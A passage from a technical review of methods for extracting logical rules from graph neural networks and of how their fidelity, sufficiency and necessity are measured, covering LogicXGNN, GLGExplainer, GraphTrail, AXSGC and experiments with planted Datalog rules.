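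Every combination of code and bits that occurs in the training graphs becomes a predicate. A graph satisfies the predicate if at least one of its nodes has that combination, so the number of such nodes doesn't matter beyond the first.

LogicXGNN then makes a table with a row for each training graph and a column for each predicate, and derives two sets of rules from it. The descriptive rules restate the rows. For example, if a graph of class 0 satisfies p1, p2 and p4, then "p1 and p2 and p4" becomes a rule for class 0. For the discriminative rules, LogicXGNN fits a second decision tree to the table. Each path from the root to a leaf is a rule, and these rules can also require a predicate to be false.

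The descriptive rules hardly summarise the training data. On BBBP, a dataset of about 2,000 molecules labelled by whether they can cross the blood-brain barrier, the 2025 version of LogicXGNN produced 1,190 descriptive rules from roughly 1,300 training molecules, compared with 42 discriminative rules.

A code and some bits are of little use to a chemist, so the last step, grounding, describes each predicate in terms of the input. If two predicates share a shape but differ in their bits, a further decision tree learns to distinguish them using the node's own features and its neighbours' predicates. If a shape has only one predicate, the researchers describe the predicate by a typical feature, chosen using expert knowledge or because it varies least.

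In the revised version, these conditions refer to positions within the shape. For example, one BBBP predicate holds in two cases. In the first, a certain position has exactly one oxygen atom and at least one bond in a certain group joins carbon to oxygen. In the second, that position has no oxygen, at least two bonds in the group join carbon to oxygen, and none joins carbon to nitrogen.

### Five graphs and six predicates

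Geng and colleagues illustrate the method with five small graphs in two classes. Each node has two features, its degree (the number of its neighbours) and a type, A or B. The network has one layer and gives each node a two-component vector. The first decision tree uses only one of these components, with a threshold of 0.18.

Going through all the nodes produces six predicates. Two of them, p1 and p2, share the code "cde85e" and differ in their bit, and so do p5 and p6, with the code "83c89e". The descriptive rules are:

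(p1 ∧ p2 ∧ p4) ∨ (p1 ∧ p5) → class 0

(p1 ∧ p2 ∧ p3) ∨ (p1 ∧ p3 ∧ p4 ∧ p6) → class 1

Only the graphs in class 1 satisfy p3, so the second decision tree reduces all this to a single test:

¬p3 → class 0

p3 → class 1

The method then grounds the predicates. A decision tree separates p1 from p2 by the node's type, which is A for p1 and B for p2. Nodes that satisfy p4 always have a p2 node as a neighbour, so p4 means "has a neighbour of type B". No other predicate has the same shape as p3, so the method looks for the feature that varies least among the four nodes that satisfy p3, which is their degree, always 2. The final rule assigns a graph to class 1 if some node has degree 2, and to class 0 otherwise.

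Geng and colleagues then restate the rule as "the graph has a cycle", because the p3 nodes occur in connected pairs that share a neighbour, and each pair forms a triangle with that neighbour. They regard both versions as correct but consider the second closer to how a person would describe the graphs.

Both versions fit the five graphs, but they are different rules. A chain of three nodes has a node of degree 2 and no cycle. Four nodes all joined to each other form several cycles, but every node has degree 3.

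The network cannot be computing the cycle rule on all graphs. Two graphs whose nodes all have type A show this. The first is a chain of seven nodes, and the second consists of a triangle and a separate chain of four. Each graph has two end nodes next to a node of degree 2, two nodes with one neighbour of degree 1 and one of degree 2, and three nodes with two neighbours of degree 2. A one-layer network has no other information about the nodes, so it must put both graphs in the same class, although only the second has a cycle.

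### Training graphs that the network gets wrong

LogicXGNN fits its rules only to training graphs that the network classifies correctly. Mutagenicity is a dataset of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. The network in the 2025 paper classified 78.1% of the Mutagenicity training graphs correctly, so more than a fifth of them were not used to fit the rules.

On the remaining graphs, the network's prediction and the true label are the same, so the data can't be used to tell whether a rule describes the network or the molecules. If the network gets every graph of a certain kind wrong, the data contains no graphs of that kind. The rules still assign such graphs to a class, but they match the network's prediction only by chance.

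The 2025 paper's results suggest that the rules partly follow the labels. On the Mutagenicity training graphs, the rules were 84.0% accurate, 5.9 percentage points more than the network, so the two must disagree on at least 5.9% of these graphs. The same calculation gives at least 6.2% on BBBP. Geng and colleagues present the higher accuracy as a sign that the rules could replace the network, but if the rules are meant to describe the network, every disagreement is an error.

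### Clusters of local explanations

GLGExplainer, an earlier method, fits its formula to the network's predictions, whether they are right or wrong. It starts from explanations of single predictions (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022, *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*). An existing tool, PGExplainer, scores every edge of a graph by how likely it is to matter for the prediction. GLGExplainer removes low-scoring edges and keeps the remaining connected pieces.

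A small GNN turns each piece into a vector. It is trained together with a few reference vectors, called prototypes, and each piece counts as an example of the nearest prototype. A graph is then described by a short list of yes-or-no values, one for each prototype. Another small neural network learns to reproduce the original network's predictions from these values, in a form that the researchers can read as a logical formula. To show what a prototype means, they draw the piece closest to it.

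On the Mutagenicity dataset, two prototypes were enough, one for the nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms) and one for everything else. The formula classifies a molecule as mutagenic if it contains a nitro group.

Another test used BAMultiShapes, a set of 1,000 random graphs to which the researchers attached up to three motifs: a house, a grid and a wheel. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two motifs. The trained network misclassified every training graph with all three, and so did GLGExplainer's formula. A method that excludes graphs the network misclassified would have had no three-motif graphs to learn from.

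The method depends heavily on PGExplainer. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that if the edges PGExplainer highlights have little to do with the prediction, no formula over the resulting pieces can match the network. A cluster can also mix different kinds of pieces. On BAMultiShapes, one prototype represented all pieces that contained two or more motifs, and a single drawing cannot show that variety.

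### Computation trees and Shapley values

*GRAPHTRAIL* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) proposed choosing the patterns according to how GNNs work. A node's computation tree has the node at its root, its neighbours below it, their neighbours (which include the node itself) below them and so on, with one level of neighbours for each layer of the network. Two nodes with the same tree always get the same vector, so no other pattern around a node can affect the result. A dataset has at most one computation tree per node, so it has far fewer trees than possible subgraphs.

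GraphTrail then ranks the trees by their Shapley values, a concept from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. A tree's Shapley value is the average improvement in how well the network predicts the true labels when the tree is added to a set of other trees. For each set, the network's average or sum over nodes includes only nodes with trees in that set. Calculating the value exactly would require trying every possible set, so GraphTrail estimates it from a sample of sets. This is fast because GraphTrail computes the vector for each tree only once.

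The trees with the highest values become the predicates. An evolutionary search then looks for a formula that combines them with "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or", and minimises:

disagreements with the network + α · (number of operators and variables)

The constant α determines how much accuracy the search gives up for a shorter formula. On most datasets, using more than about 50 trees brought little further improvement.

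For Mutagenicity, GraphTrail's formula contains four of the eight chemical groups that toxicologists use to recognise mutagens, and structures that could be parts of two others. But its formulas only test whether a tree occurs, so they cannot require a molecule to have two nitro groups. The drawings are also ambiguous, because different neighbourhoods can have the same tree. For example, a ring of three atoms and a ring of six give the same tree if all the atoms are identical, because every atom has two neighbours.

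### Formulas that count neighbours

Rules built from readable conditions don't need drawings. In *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks*, Pluska, Welke and colleagues (2024) fit decision trees whose tests are formulas in an extension of C2. C2 is first-order logic with only two variables, but with quantifiers such as "there are at least three". It can express both of the small network's rules.

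Pluska and colleagues report that the trees are about as accurate as the networks they come from. If C2 can express the true rule behind the data, the trees are more accurate than the networks, so their predictions must differ from the networks' on some inputs.

### Typical nodes and rules in plain language

Since a neighbourhood rarely occurs twice in a large graph, *GnnXemplar* looks for nodes with similar vectors instead of recurring subgraphs. For each node, it finds the k training nodes with the closest vectors among those with the same predicted class. A node that appears in many of these lists is typical of its class and can serve as an exemplar.

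The method picks a limited number of exemplars so that as many nodes as possible have at least one of them in their list. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the node that covers the most nodes not yet covered. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. For large graphs, the method computes the lists for only a random sample of nodes. A sample of about 3,000 is enough to estimate how typical a given node is to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the graph.

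A large language model then writes a rule for each exemplar. It receives examples of nodes that the exemplar covers and nodes that it does not, and writes a short Python program to tell them apart. The method runs the program, returns the errors to the language model and asks for an improved version, repeating this until the program is accurate enough on separate validation nodes or the number of attempts reaches a limit. The language model then translates the program into English. A rule for fraudulent accounts might be "makes more than ten transactions a week, averaging less than $100, and differs from most of its neighbours in how often it does so". The explanation of a class joins the rules for all its exemplars with "or".

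In a study with 60 participants, people preferred these texts to drawings of subgraphs. However, the validation nodes test only the program, not the translation that users read. The 63% guarantee applies to how many nodes have an exemplar and doesn't ensure that the rules are right.

### Rules from minimal explanations

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* describes AXSGC, a method whose patterns come with a proof. It works for simple graph convolution (SGC), a type of GNN without activation functions between its layers. For example, if the nodes are scientific papers and the features are words, each word in a paper or a nearby paper adds a fixed amount to the score of each class.

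Suppose an SGC classifies a paper as genetics, with computer science as the only other class. Four words change genetics' lead over computer science by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, a total of 0.6. AXSGC tries to leave out each word in turn. It assumes the worst case, in which omitted words that favour genetics disappear from the text and omitted words that count against it stay.

Without the first word, the worst-case lead is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the algorithm can drop that word. It must then keep the second and third words, because dropping either would make the lead negative. It can drop the fourth, since the worst case already includes it. The explanation therefore consists of the second and third words. If the algorithm had started with the third word, it would have ended with the first word alone.

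The guarantee covers only the removal of words. If a new word worth −0.3 replaced the first word, the lead would fall to −0.2 and the prediction would change.

To generalise from single papers, AXSGC uses predicates of the form "this word is part of the explanation, at a distance of k steps". It then fits a decision tree to the network's predictions. The researchers ran LogicXGNN on the same networks, with trees of the same maximum depth:

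| Dataset | Network accuracy | AXSGC fidelity | AXSGC rules | LogicXGNN fidelity | LogicXGNN rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100% | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 74.4% | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 61.7% | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

BAShapes is an artificial graph, and the other three are citation networks. The accuracy for PubMed may be a misprint, because it is identical to AXSGC's fidelity and far above the accuracy on the other two citation networks.

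AXSGC has an advantage in this comparison that is unrelated to the quality of its rules, because its predicates already contain information about the prediction the rules are supposed to reproduce. AXSGC uses the network's predicted class to compute an explanation, and keeps only words that favour this class over some other class. For example, if a paper contains "neuron" and the network classifies it as genetics, the explanation may omit "neuron" because the word counts against genetics.

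This also means that nobody can apply the rules to a new paper without running the network first. The most widely applicable rule for BAShapes assigns a node to class 0 if the node has a high degree and the explanation includes no neighbour of degree 2. A node can still satisfy the second condition if it has such a neighbour outside the explanation.

Explanations of single nodes are often too long to read. On Cora, half contain more than 30 words, counting a word once for each paper it occurs in. On PubMed, the median is 292 words and the longest has 45,288.

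### Comparing the reported scores

The following table shows the fidelity the researchers report for networks that classify whole graphs. The last column gives the accuracy of the networks that LogicXGNN explains, and a dash marks a missing figure. NCI1 contains molecules tested against cancer cells, and IMDB contains graphs that link actors who appear in the same film.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, original | GLGExplainer, rerun | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN | Network accuracy |
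|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 96% | 48% | 87% | 82.7% | 80.5% |
| Mutagenicity | 81% | 62% | 72% | 81.4% | 78.7% |
| NCI1 | – | 57% | 72% | 73.8% | 70.6% |
| BBBP | – | – | – | 85.3% | 80.9% |
| IMDB | – | – | – | 74.2% | 74.5% |

Only the third and fourth columns are directly comparable. Armgaan and colleagues ran GLGExplainer and GraphTrail on the same networks and data, and GraphTrail did better on all three datasets. They could not reproduce GLGExplainer's original scores and found that one cause was test data leaking into the Mutagenicity experiment. Geng and colleagues also found that GLGExplainer's results vary widely between runs, and its developers confirmed this to them.

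The original GLGExplainer score measures how often the small neural network, rather than the formula, agrees with the GNN. Azzolin and colleagues report that the two rates of agreement are close when each piece counts as an example of exactly one prototype. Without this restriction, the neural network still agreed well with the GNN, but the formula was less than half as faithful.

LogicXGNN's scores come from different networks and a stricter test. The test gives more weight to the rarer class, checks for the predicates in the input graph itself, and counts a graph as an error if it satisfies the rules for both classes or for neither.

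Geng and colleagues also ran LogicXGNN on three much larger datasets from online platforms, three times each, with four processor cores:

| Dataset | Graphs | Fidelity | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit Threads | 203,088 | 86.8–88.0% | 66–70 minutes |
| Twitch Egos | 127,094 | 55.0–57.8% | 122–138 minutes |
| GitHub Stargazers | 12,725 | 59.5–66.9% | 198–223 minutes |

All three datasets have two classes, so a rule that always predicts the same class scores 50% if the weights balance the classes. The Twitch rules score barely higher than that, so they reveal little about the network, although the method finishes in about two hours.

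### What these methods offer and what they leave unproved

The main argument for surrogates is that they work on the networks people already use. Geng and colleagues applied LogicXGNN to four common types of GNN, and on Mutagenicity its fidelity was between 77% and 81% for all of them. The theorems about monotonic networks would not apply to these models without retraining. Surrogate rules can also be short. For Mutagenicity, the revised LogicXGNN paper gives a complete set of eight rules with three conditions each, which a chemist can read in a few minutes. By comparison, the smallest exact program for the benchmarks in the section on provable extraction had 142 rules.

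A short list of fitted rules is a good source of hypotheses about the network. Researchers used GLGExplainer's formula to identify a category of graphs that the network misclassified, and they could confirm the error by running the network on those graphs.

None of these methods proves that its final rules are sound, and some rules can be shown to be unsound. LogicXGNN's toy rule puts a graph in class 1 if some node has degree 2. Suppose the toy network predicts class 1 when the average of the informative component is at least 0.18. A six-node graph in class 1 might have an average of 0.3, and a six-node graph in class 0 might have an average of 0.1.

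Combining the two into one graph, without connecting them, gives an average of 0.2, and the network still predicts class 1. Adding a second copy of the class 0 graph lowers the average to 0.17, and the network predicts class 0. But the combined graph still has a node of degree 2, so the rule assigns it to class 1.

The same construction works against any rule that only requires certain patterns to be present, if the network averages over all nodes and clearly assigns at least one graph to another class. Enough copies of that graph will outweigh the patterns, however much they contribute to the prediction. Such combined graphs are plausible inputs, since chemical datasets often store a salt as two unconnected parts.

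Many of LogicXGNN's rules also require certain patterns to be absent, and the construction does not necessarily refute these rules. Such a rule can be sound only if every graph that the network clearly assigns to another class contains at least one of the forbidden patterns. If one of those graphs contained none of them, adding copies of it would change the network's prediction while the rule still applied. The fitting procedure does not check this condition, and checking a finite set of training graphs could not establish it.

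## What agreement scores show and what they miss

Fitted rules come without proofs, so the main evidence for them is their measured fidelity to the network. However, rules that capture none of a network's behaviour can get the same score as rules that capture most of it.

### A rule that ignores the graph

Suppose a network predicts "positive" for 90 of 100 test graphs. A rule with an empty body assigns every graph to the positive class, so its fidelity is 90%. Another rule set might match the network on 81 of the 90 positive graphs and 9 of the 10 negative ones. Its fidelity is also 90%, but unlike the empty rule, it can tell the classes apart.

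The remedy is to measure agreement separately for each class and take the average:

balanced fidelity = ½ · (agreement on the network's positives) + ½ · (agreement on its negatives)

The empty rule now scores (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, while the other rule set still scores 90%. But balancing makes the score more sensitive to chance, because with only ten negative graphs, each one changes the score by five percentage points.

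A simple model trained directly on the data is another useful baseline. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. But it accounted for only 67% of the variation in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained on those costs. The surrogate missed whatever made the network better than a linear model. Rules for a GNN could have the same problem if the few graphs on which they disagree with the network are the difficult ones.

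### Testing the rules that readers see

Grounding turns a formula's abstract concepts into subgraphs. If researchers measure fidelity before this step, the score applies to the formula and not to the subgraphs.

*GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how large the difference can be. It uses self-explainable GNNs, in which an extractor selects part of the graph and a classifier predicts from that part alone. The graphs contain red and blue nodes, and a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which do not affect the class.

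The extractor can select the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and the green node otherwise. The classifier then only has to check the selected node's colour. The model is always right, but its explanations never include a red or blue node.

If someone turned these explanations into two rules, "violet means positive" and "green means negative", the rules would agree with the model every time on the selected nodes. But they would be useless on whole graphs, because every graph contains both colours.

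According to *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), models that base their predictions on learned prototypes have explanations that are faithful to those prototypes by construction. However, translating a prototype into a subgraph is usually inexact, so this guarantee does not extend to the subgraphs shown as explanations.

The stricter test behind LogicXGNN's scores measures agreement after grounding. Geng and colleagues call the result data-grounded fidelity:

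data-grounded fidelity = (total weight of the matching graphs) / (total weight of all test graphs)

The score gives more weight to graphs from rarer classes. It counts a graph as a match only if the rule for the network's predicted class holds and no other class's rule does. The rules about green and violet nodes would therefore score 0%, because both hold for every graph.

Two further measures concern the subgraphs. Validity is the share of an explanation's subgraphs that occur as fragments of molecules in the dataset. Coverage is the share of a class's graphs that the rules still classify correctly after all invalid subgraphs are removed.

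### The dispute over GraphTrail

Geng and colleagues used these measures to criticise GraphTrail, which builds formulas from computation trees. In their introduction, they state that GraphTrail scored 66% in its concept space on Mutagenicity, although none of its explanation subgraphs was chemically valid or matched the data. Their results tables instead report a score of 73.9% in concept space and 65.9% after grounding, with 61.9% of the subgraphs valid. The statement in the introduction may refer to a simplified set of rules that they drew as an illustration.

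The evidence is clearer on BBBP, the blood-brain barrier dataset. GraphTrail's fidelity there was 97.2% in concept space, but its data-grounded fidelity was 50.0%, and none of its subgraphs was valid in any of three runs. A formula that requires fragments no molecule contains gives the same answer for every molecule, and a constant answer scores exactly 50%.

The table compares the scores before and after grounding, averaged over three runs. A dash means that the method found no rules.

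| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, graphs | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% | 79.8% |
| BBBP | 52.5% | – | 97.2% | 50.0% |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2% | 39.0% | 73.9% | 65.9% |
| NCI1 | 58.1% | 9.6% | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| IMDB | 53.5% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 35.4% |

LogicXGNN, Geng and colleagues' own method, scored higher than both after grounding on every dataset.

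GLGExplainer's 0% on IMDB and GraphTrail's 50% on BBBP reflect similar failures, in which the subgraphs used in the rules match no graph. The scores differ because GLGExplainer has a rule for each class, so when no rule held on IMDB, every graph counted as an error. GraphTrail has a rule for only one class and assigns all other graphs to the other class, so it still gets that other class right when its subgraphs match nothing.

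This shortcut is visible in the coverage scores. On BBBP, GraphTrail's coverage was 0% for both classes. On Mutagenicity, it was 78.5% for one class and 0% for the other, while LogicXGNN's was 82.6% and 80.1%. LogicXGNN's subgraphs were all valid on both datasets, but on BBBP its coverage was 98.2% for one class and only 47.9% for the other.

Geng and colleagues traced the invalid subgraphs to an error in GraphTrail's code. The program stores each computation tree twice, once with atom types and once with node numbers, and combines the two to draw a subgraph. It assumes that both versions list the nodes in the same order. When they don't, atoms end up in the wrong places. A comment in the code already marks this assumption as incorrect.

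According to Geng and colleagues, GraphTrail's developers acknowledged that impossible structures, such as a hydrogen atom in a ring, can appear, and said they had redrawn the subgraphs in their paper by hand. They said the error does not affect fidelity because they calculate fidelity from the computation trees.

A formula can match the network closely even if the program draws its concepts wrongly, but a chemist who receives only the drawings cannot use that formula. Correcting the drawing code would not fully solve this, because different neighbourhoods can have the same computation tree.

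The critics also propose a rival method, LogicXGNN, and parts of their test favour it. GLGExplainer and GraphTrail have to match one representative subgraph per concept, whereas LogicXGNN can also use general conditions learned for each predicate. Its decision trees always assign exactly one class, so it never loses points for ambiguity. The critics also report its best result across several tree depths. Requiring rules to work on actual graphs is reasonable, but the size of LogicXGNN's lead depends partly on these choices.

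*GnnXemplar*, which also proposes a competing method, reports similar failures in node classification. Some rules from the method GNNInterpreter could not be applied to any node. GLGExplainer failed on several datasets because its small neural network did not imitate the GNN well enough, or because its logical formula did not match that network.

### Different runs, different rules

Geng and colleagues also measured stability, the number of subgraphs that appear in all three runs divided by the number in the run with the most subgraphs. For example, if that run has eight subgraphs and three of them appear in every run, stability is 37.5%. On Mutagenicity, GraphTrail scored 37.5%, GLGExplainer 40.0% and LogicXGNN 66.7%. On BBBP, GraphTrail scored 20.0% and LogicXGNN 60.0%.

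GraphTrail confirms that its subgraphs can change with the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, while its fidelity remains stable. If several formulas have about the same fidelity, that score cannot show which one describes the network best.

Some of the variation may reflect real differences between the GNNs, because the seed also affected their training. Two networks trained from different starting weights can follow different rules, and a faithful method should then give different answers. To measure the instability of the method alone, researchers would have to repeat the extraction on the same trained network.

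The results also depend on the number of concepts. With three per class, LogicXGNN was almost perfectly stable. The published comparison used five or six per class because this distinguished the methods better.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Another way to test an explanation is to change the graph and run the network again. An explanation is sufficient if changing the rest of the graph does not change the prediction, and necessary if changing the part of the graph it identifies does.

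Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, define scores for both properties. Let s be the probability that a random change to the rest of the graph alters the prediction, and n the probability that a random change to the explanation does. Then:

Suf = exp(−s)

Nec = 1 − exp(−n)

Faith = 2 · Suf · Nec / (Suf + Nec)

Suf is 1 if no change to the graph outside the explanation alters the prediction, and about 0.37 if every such change does. Nec is 0 if no change to the explanation alters the prediction, and about 0.63 if every such change does. Faith is the harmonic mean of Suf and Nec, so it is 0 whenever Nec is 0.

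The small network described earlier gives a node 0.5 for property A and 0.3 for each neighbour with property B, and predicts H when the score reaches 1. A node with A and three B-neighbours scores 1.4. If the explanation consists of A and two of those neighbours, deleting the third leaves a score of 1.1, so the network still predicts H and Suf is 1.

For the same network and explanation, necessity (Nec) depends on how much of the explanation the test deletes. Deleting all of it leaves a score of 0.3 and removes the prediction, which gives a Nec of 0.63. If the test deletes one of the three items at random, only deleting A removes the prediction, so n is 1/3 and Nec is 0.28.

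Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, prove that the choice of which changes a test makes to the graph can shift a score across its entire range. The choice also changed which of three models scored best on an artificial dataset. When the test could replace the rest of the graph with material from another graph, LECI had the highest sufficiency, with 81 points to GSAT's 78. When the test only deleted edges, GSAT led by 84 to 82.

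Fidelity+, a common necessity score, measures how much the prediction changes when the whole explanation is deleted, so it does not penalise irrelevant content. For example, in a one-layer network, a node receives information only from its direct neighbours. If the node is at the end of a long chain, deleting its one edge changes the prediction as much as deleting the whole chain, so an explanation with only that edge gets the same score as one that includes every edge.

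To correct this, Azzolin and colleagues delete a fixed number of edges from the explanation, so the more irrelevant edges it contains, the less likely the test is to delete a relevant one. When they expanded GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the corrected score fell from 54 to 34, while an existing score based on deleting a random share of the explanation rose slightly, from 18 to 21.

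Papers also name these scores inconsistently. Azzolin and colleagues classify fidelity+ as a measure of necessity, but *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) gives "sufficiency" as another name for it. Readers therefore need to check what was deleted in each test before comparing results.

### Minimal explanations with zero faithfulness

An explanation can be logically correct and still get the lowest possible faithfulness score. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues prove this with a classifier that labels a graph positive if it has at least one edge. In a triangle, any single edge is a minimal explanation, since one edge is enough for the positive label. Deleting that edge leaves two others, so the label stays the same, and both the necessity score (Nec) and the overall faithfulness score (Faith) are zero.

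The rule behind this explanation, "a graph with an edge is positive", is sound. The explanation's necessity score is low because any one of the triangle's three edges is enough for the prediction, and the explanation includes only one. An explanation would have to include all three edges to score above zero. A Datalog rule also states just one sufficient condition, so a low necessity score is not evidence that the rule is unsound.

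A different weakness of minimal explanations is that two classifiers with different rules can share them, which matters when researchers combine the explanations into rules for a whole model. Azzolin and colleagues compare the classifier above with one that labels a graph positive if every node has at least one edge. When both label a graph positive, any single edge is a minimal explanation for either classifier. When both label it negative, any single node is a minimal explanation. The two classifiers therefore have the same minimal explanations on every graph where they agree. But they disagree on a graph with one edge and a separate node, and nobody could predict this from the explanations.

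Tests that alter the input can also accept explanations known to be wrong. Azzolin and colleagues (2026) trained models to give irrelevant explanations, like the green and violet nodes, then measured how often existing tests rejected them. A sufficiency test that replaces the rest of the graph rejected at most 3% of these explanations on the red-and-blue dataset, but 99% on graphs made from images of handwritten digits. The researchers' own test, which considers many more kinds of change, rejected nearly all the wrong explanations on the digit graphs but only about half on the red-and-blue ones.

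### What it means to remove an edge

Deleting part of a graph can produce an input unlike anything the network saw in training. A molecule that loses a bond, for example, may no longer be chemically possible. The prediction may then change because the bond mattered or because the network behaves erratically on impossible molecules.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) considers deletion tests for image classifiers unreliable for this reason. It also cites work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features. Some researchers retrain or fine-tune the network on damaged graphs before testing it. This makes the damaged graphs familiar to the network, but the test no longer examines the original network.

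There are also two ways to remove an edge (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*). Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, and the network recalculates everything that depends on the number of neighbours. Message suppression keeps the edge but replaces the message it carries with zeros.

Structural deletion and message suppression can lead to different predictions in the mean version of the small network. A second neighbour without B lowers a node's score from 0.8 to 0.65, below the threshold of 0.7. Structural deletion of the edge to that neighbour brings the score back to 0.8, and the network predicts H. After message suppression, the neighbour still counts in the mean, so the score stays at 0.65 and the network does not predict H.

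Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree if adding zeros does not affect the aggregation and the weights of the remaining edges stay fixed. Sums meet these conditions, as does max when no values are negative, so the choice of method makes no difference for the monotonic networks with exact rules. The choice can matter for GCN, which adjusts for the number of neighbours, and for GATv2, which divides attention weights among them.

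To measure the effect, the researchers ranked edges by importance twice, once based on each removal method. They then tested each ranking with both methods, removing up to half of the edges from the top down and recording how much the output changed. In nine of eleven combinations of dataset and network, each ranking caused the larger change under the method it was based on. An explanation method can therefore score higher in a comparison simply because the test removes edges the same way it does.

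The effect was weaker for GNNExplainer, a popular tool for highlighting edges. Its rankings showed this pattern in four of the eleven combinations, and repeated runs on the same graph often gave different results. Di Mauro and colleagues think the right removal method depends on the question. Structural deletion suits questions about a missing relation, while message suppression suits questions about the information passed along an existing one.

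### The same outputs from different computations

Even if a rule and a network agree on every output, they may reach those outputs in different ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which deals with neural networks in general, gives an example. A system copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal components and outputs 1 if either component is 1. An explanation that uses only the first component matches every output, and so does one that uses only the second, so comparing inputs with outputs cannot show which is right.

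Intervening inside the system can expose errors that agreement scores miss. With an input of 0, setting the first component to 1 changes the output to 1, but an explanation that includes only the second component predicts 0. Only the explanation with both components predicts the result of every such intervention.

The equivalence theorems for monotonic GNNs also concern outputs. The small network adds up numbers, while its equivalent program lists combinations of facts that are enough for a prediction. Someone who only wants to know what the network will predict can use the program instead, but it does not show which weight to change to correct a fault. The programs with negation for max GNNs describe the computation more closely, since their auxiliary predicates record the value of every channel after every layer.

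### Controls with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis, which did not correct for the large number of comparisons made, found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

The paper recommends a similar check for neural networks, which is to apply the same explanation method to copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of random copies, the p-value is:

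p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies, of which three score at least as high as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

One experiment trained a simple classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the internal vectors of BERT, a language model. The classifier did much better than guessing at every layer, but its accuracy was not significantly different from the results for 100 randomised copies of BERT at any layer. In a test on parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies. Much of the information was already in the input and survived the random layers.

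A GNN with random weights still combines information from neighbours, so its vectors can reflect how many neighbours a node has. Finding that number in a trained network's vectors therefore does not show that the network learned it during training.

Extracting rules from random networks helps test the claim that rules extracted from a trained network reveal what it learned from its data. If the rules for random networks score just as well on fidelity, the score does not support that claim. High fidelity to a random network would not prove that the extraction method is wrong, because a random network also computes something that rules can describe correctly.

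Researchers can test the extraction method itself by randomising the explanation and leaving the network unchanged. Kumar and Ahuja replaced the concepts in explanations of image classifiers with random ones, which should lower the faithfulness score. Earlier measures failed this check. Some used complicated surrogates to reconstruct the network's internal vectors from the concepts, so a high score could reflect the surrogate's power more than the quality of the concepts. Kumar and Ahuja use a simple linear surrogate instead.

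Rule extraction from GNNs needs a similar control when there are many candidate predicates. LogicXGNN's rules for BAMultiShapes include a predicate numbered 4,495, although the training set has only 800 graphs. With so many candidates, a decision tree can find some that separate the training classes by chance. Testing on new graphs reveals part of this overfitting. Refitting the tree with the same number of random predicates would show how much of its fidelity depends on the extracted ones.

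## Experiments on data with known rules

Nobody knows in advance which rules a network should learn from real data. Experimenters can instead generate part of the data with their own rules and check whether the trained network follows them. Morris and colleagues did this with R-GCN in 2024 and found that even networks with over 99% accuracy had no sound Datalog rules.

### How the researchers planted the rules

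Morris and colleagues used LogInfer, a framework that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. LogInfer applies a chosen set of rules to an existing knowledge graph and adds the conclusions to it. The planted rules followed four patterns:

| Pattern | Form |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | R(x, y) → S(x, y) |
| Symmetry | R(x, y) → R(y, x) |
| Cup | T(w, x) ∧ R(x, y) ∧ S(y, z) → P(x, y) |
| Non-monotonic hierarchy | R(x, y) ∧ not S(y, z) → T(x, y) |

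The non-monotonic pattern has an exception. For example, people who have booked a course attend it, unless somebody has cancelled the course:

booked(x, y) ∧ not cancelledBy(y, z) → attends(x, y)

No monotonic network can follow this rule, because adding a cancellation removes a conclusion.

The researchers planted the rules in WN18RR and FB15K-237. WN-hier, for instance, is WN18RR with hierarchy rules, and FB-sym is FB15K-237 with symmetry rules. To make the rules as easy to learn as possible in two "superhier" datasets, they added many more conclusions, so that most of the true test facts follow from simple rules.

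The networks had to distinguish hidden true facts from false ones. The researchers made each false fact by swapping the predicate of a true one. Swapping an entity would have made the test too easy, because the encoding excludes any pair of entities that no fact already joins.

For every dataset, the researchers trained two-layer R-GCNs from ten random starting points. They also trained a version kept monotonic by setting negative weights to zero after every training step.

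### Outputs that never lose predictions

A network with negative weights can still have some outputs that behave monotonically. Morris and colleagues classify each channel by what happens to its value when someone adds facts to the graph:

- The value of an increasing channel never goes down.
- The value of a decreasing channel never goes up.
- The value of a stable channel never changes.
- For an undetermined channel, the signs of the weights do not settle the matter.

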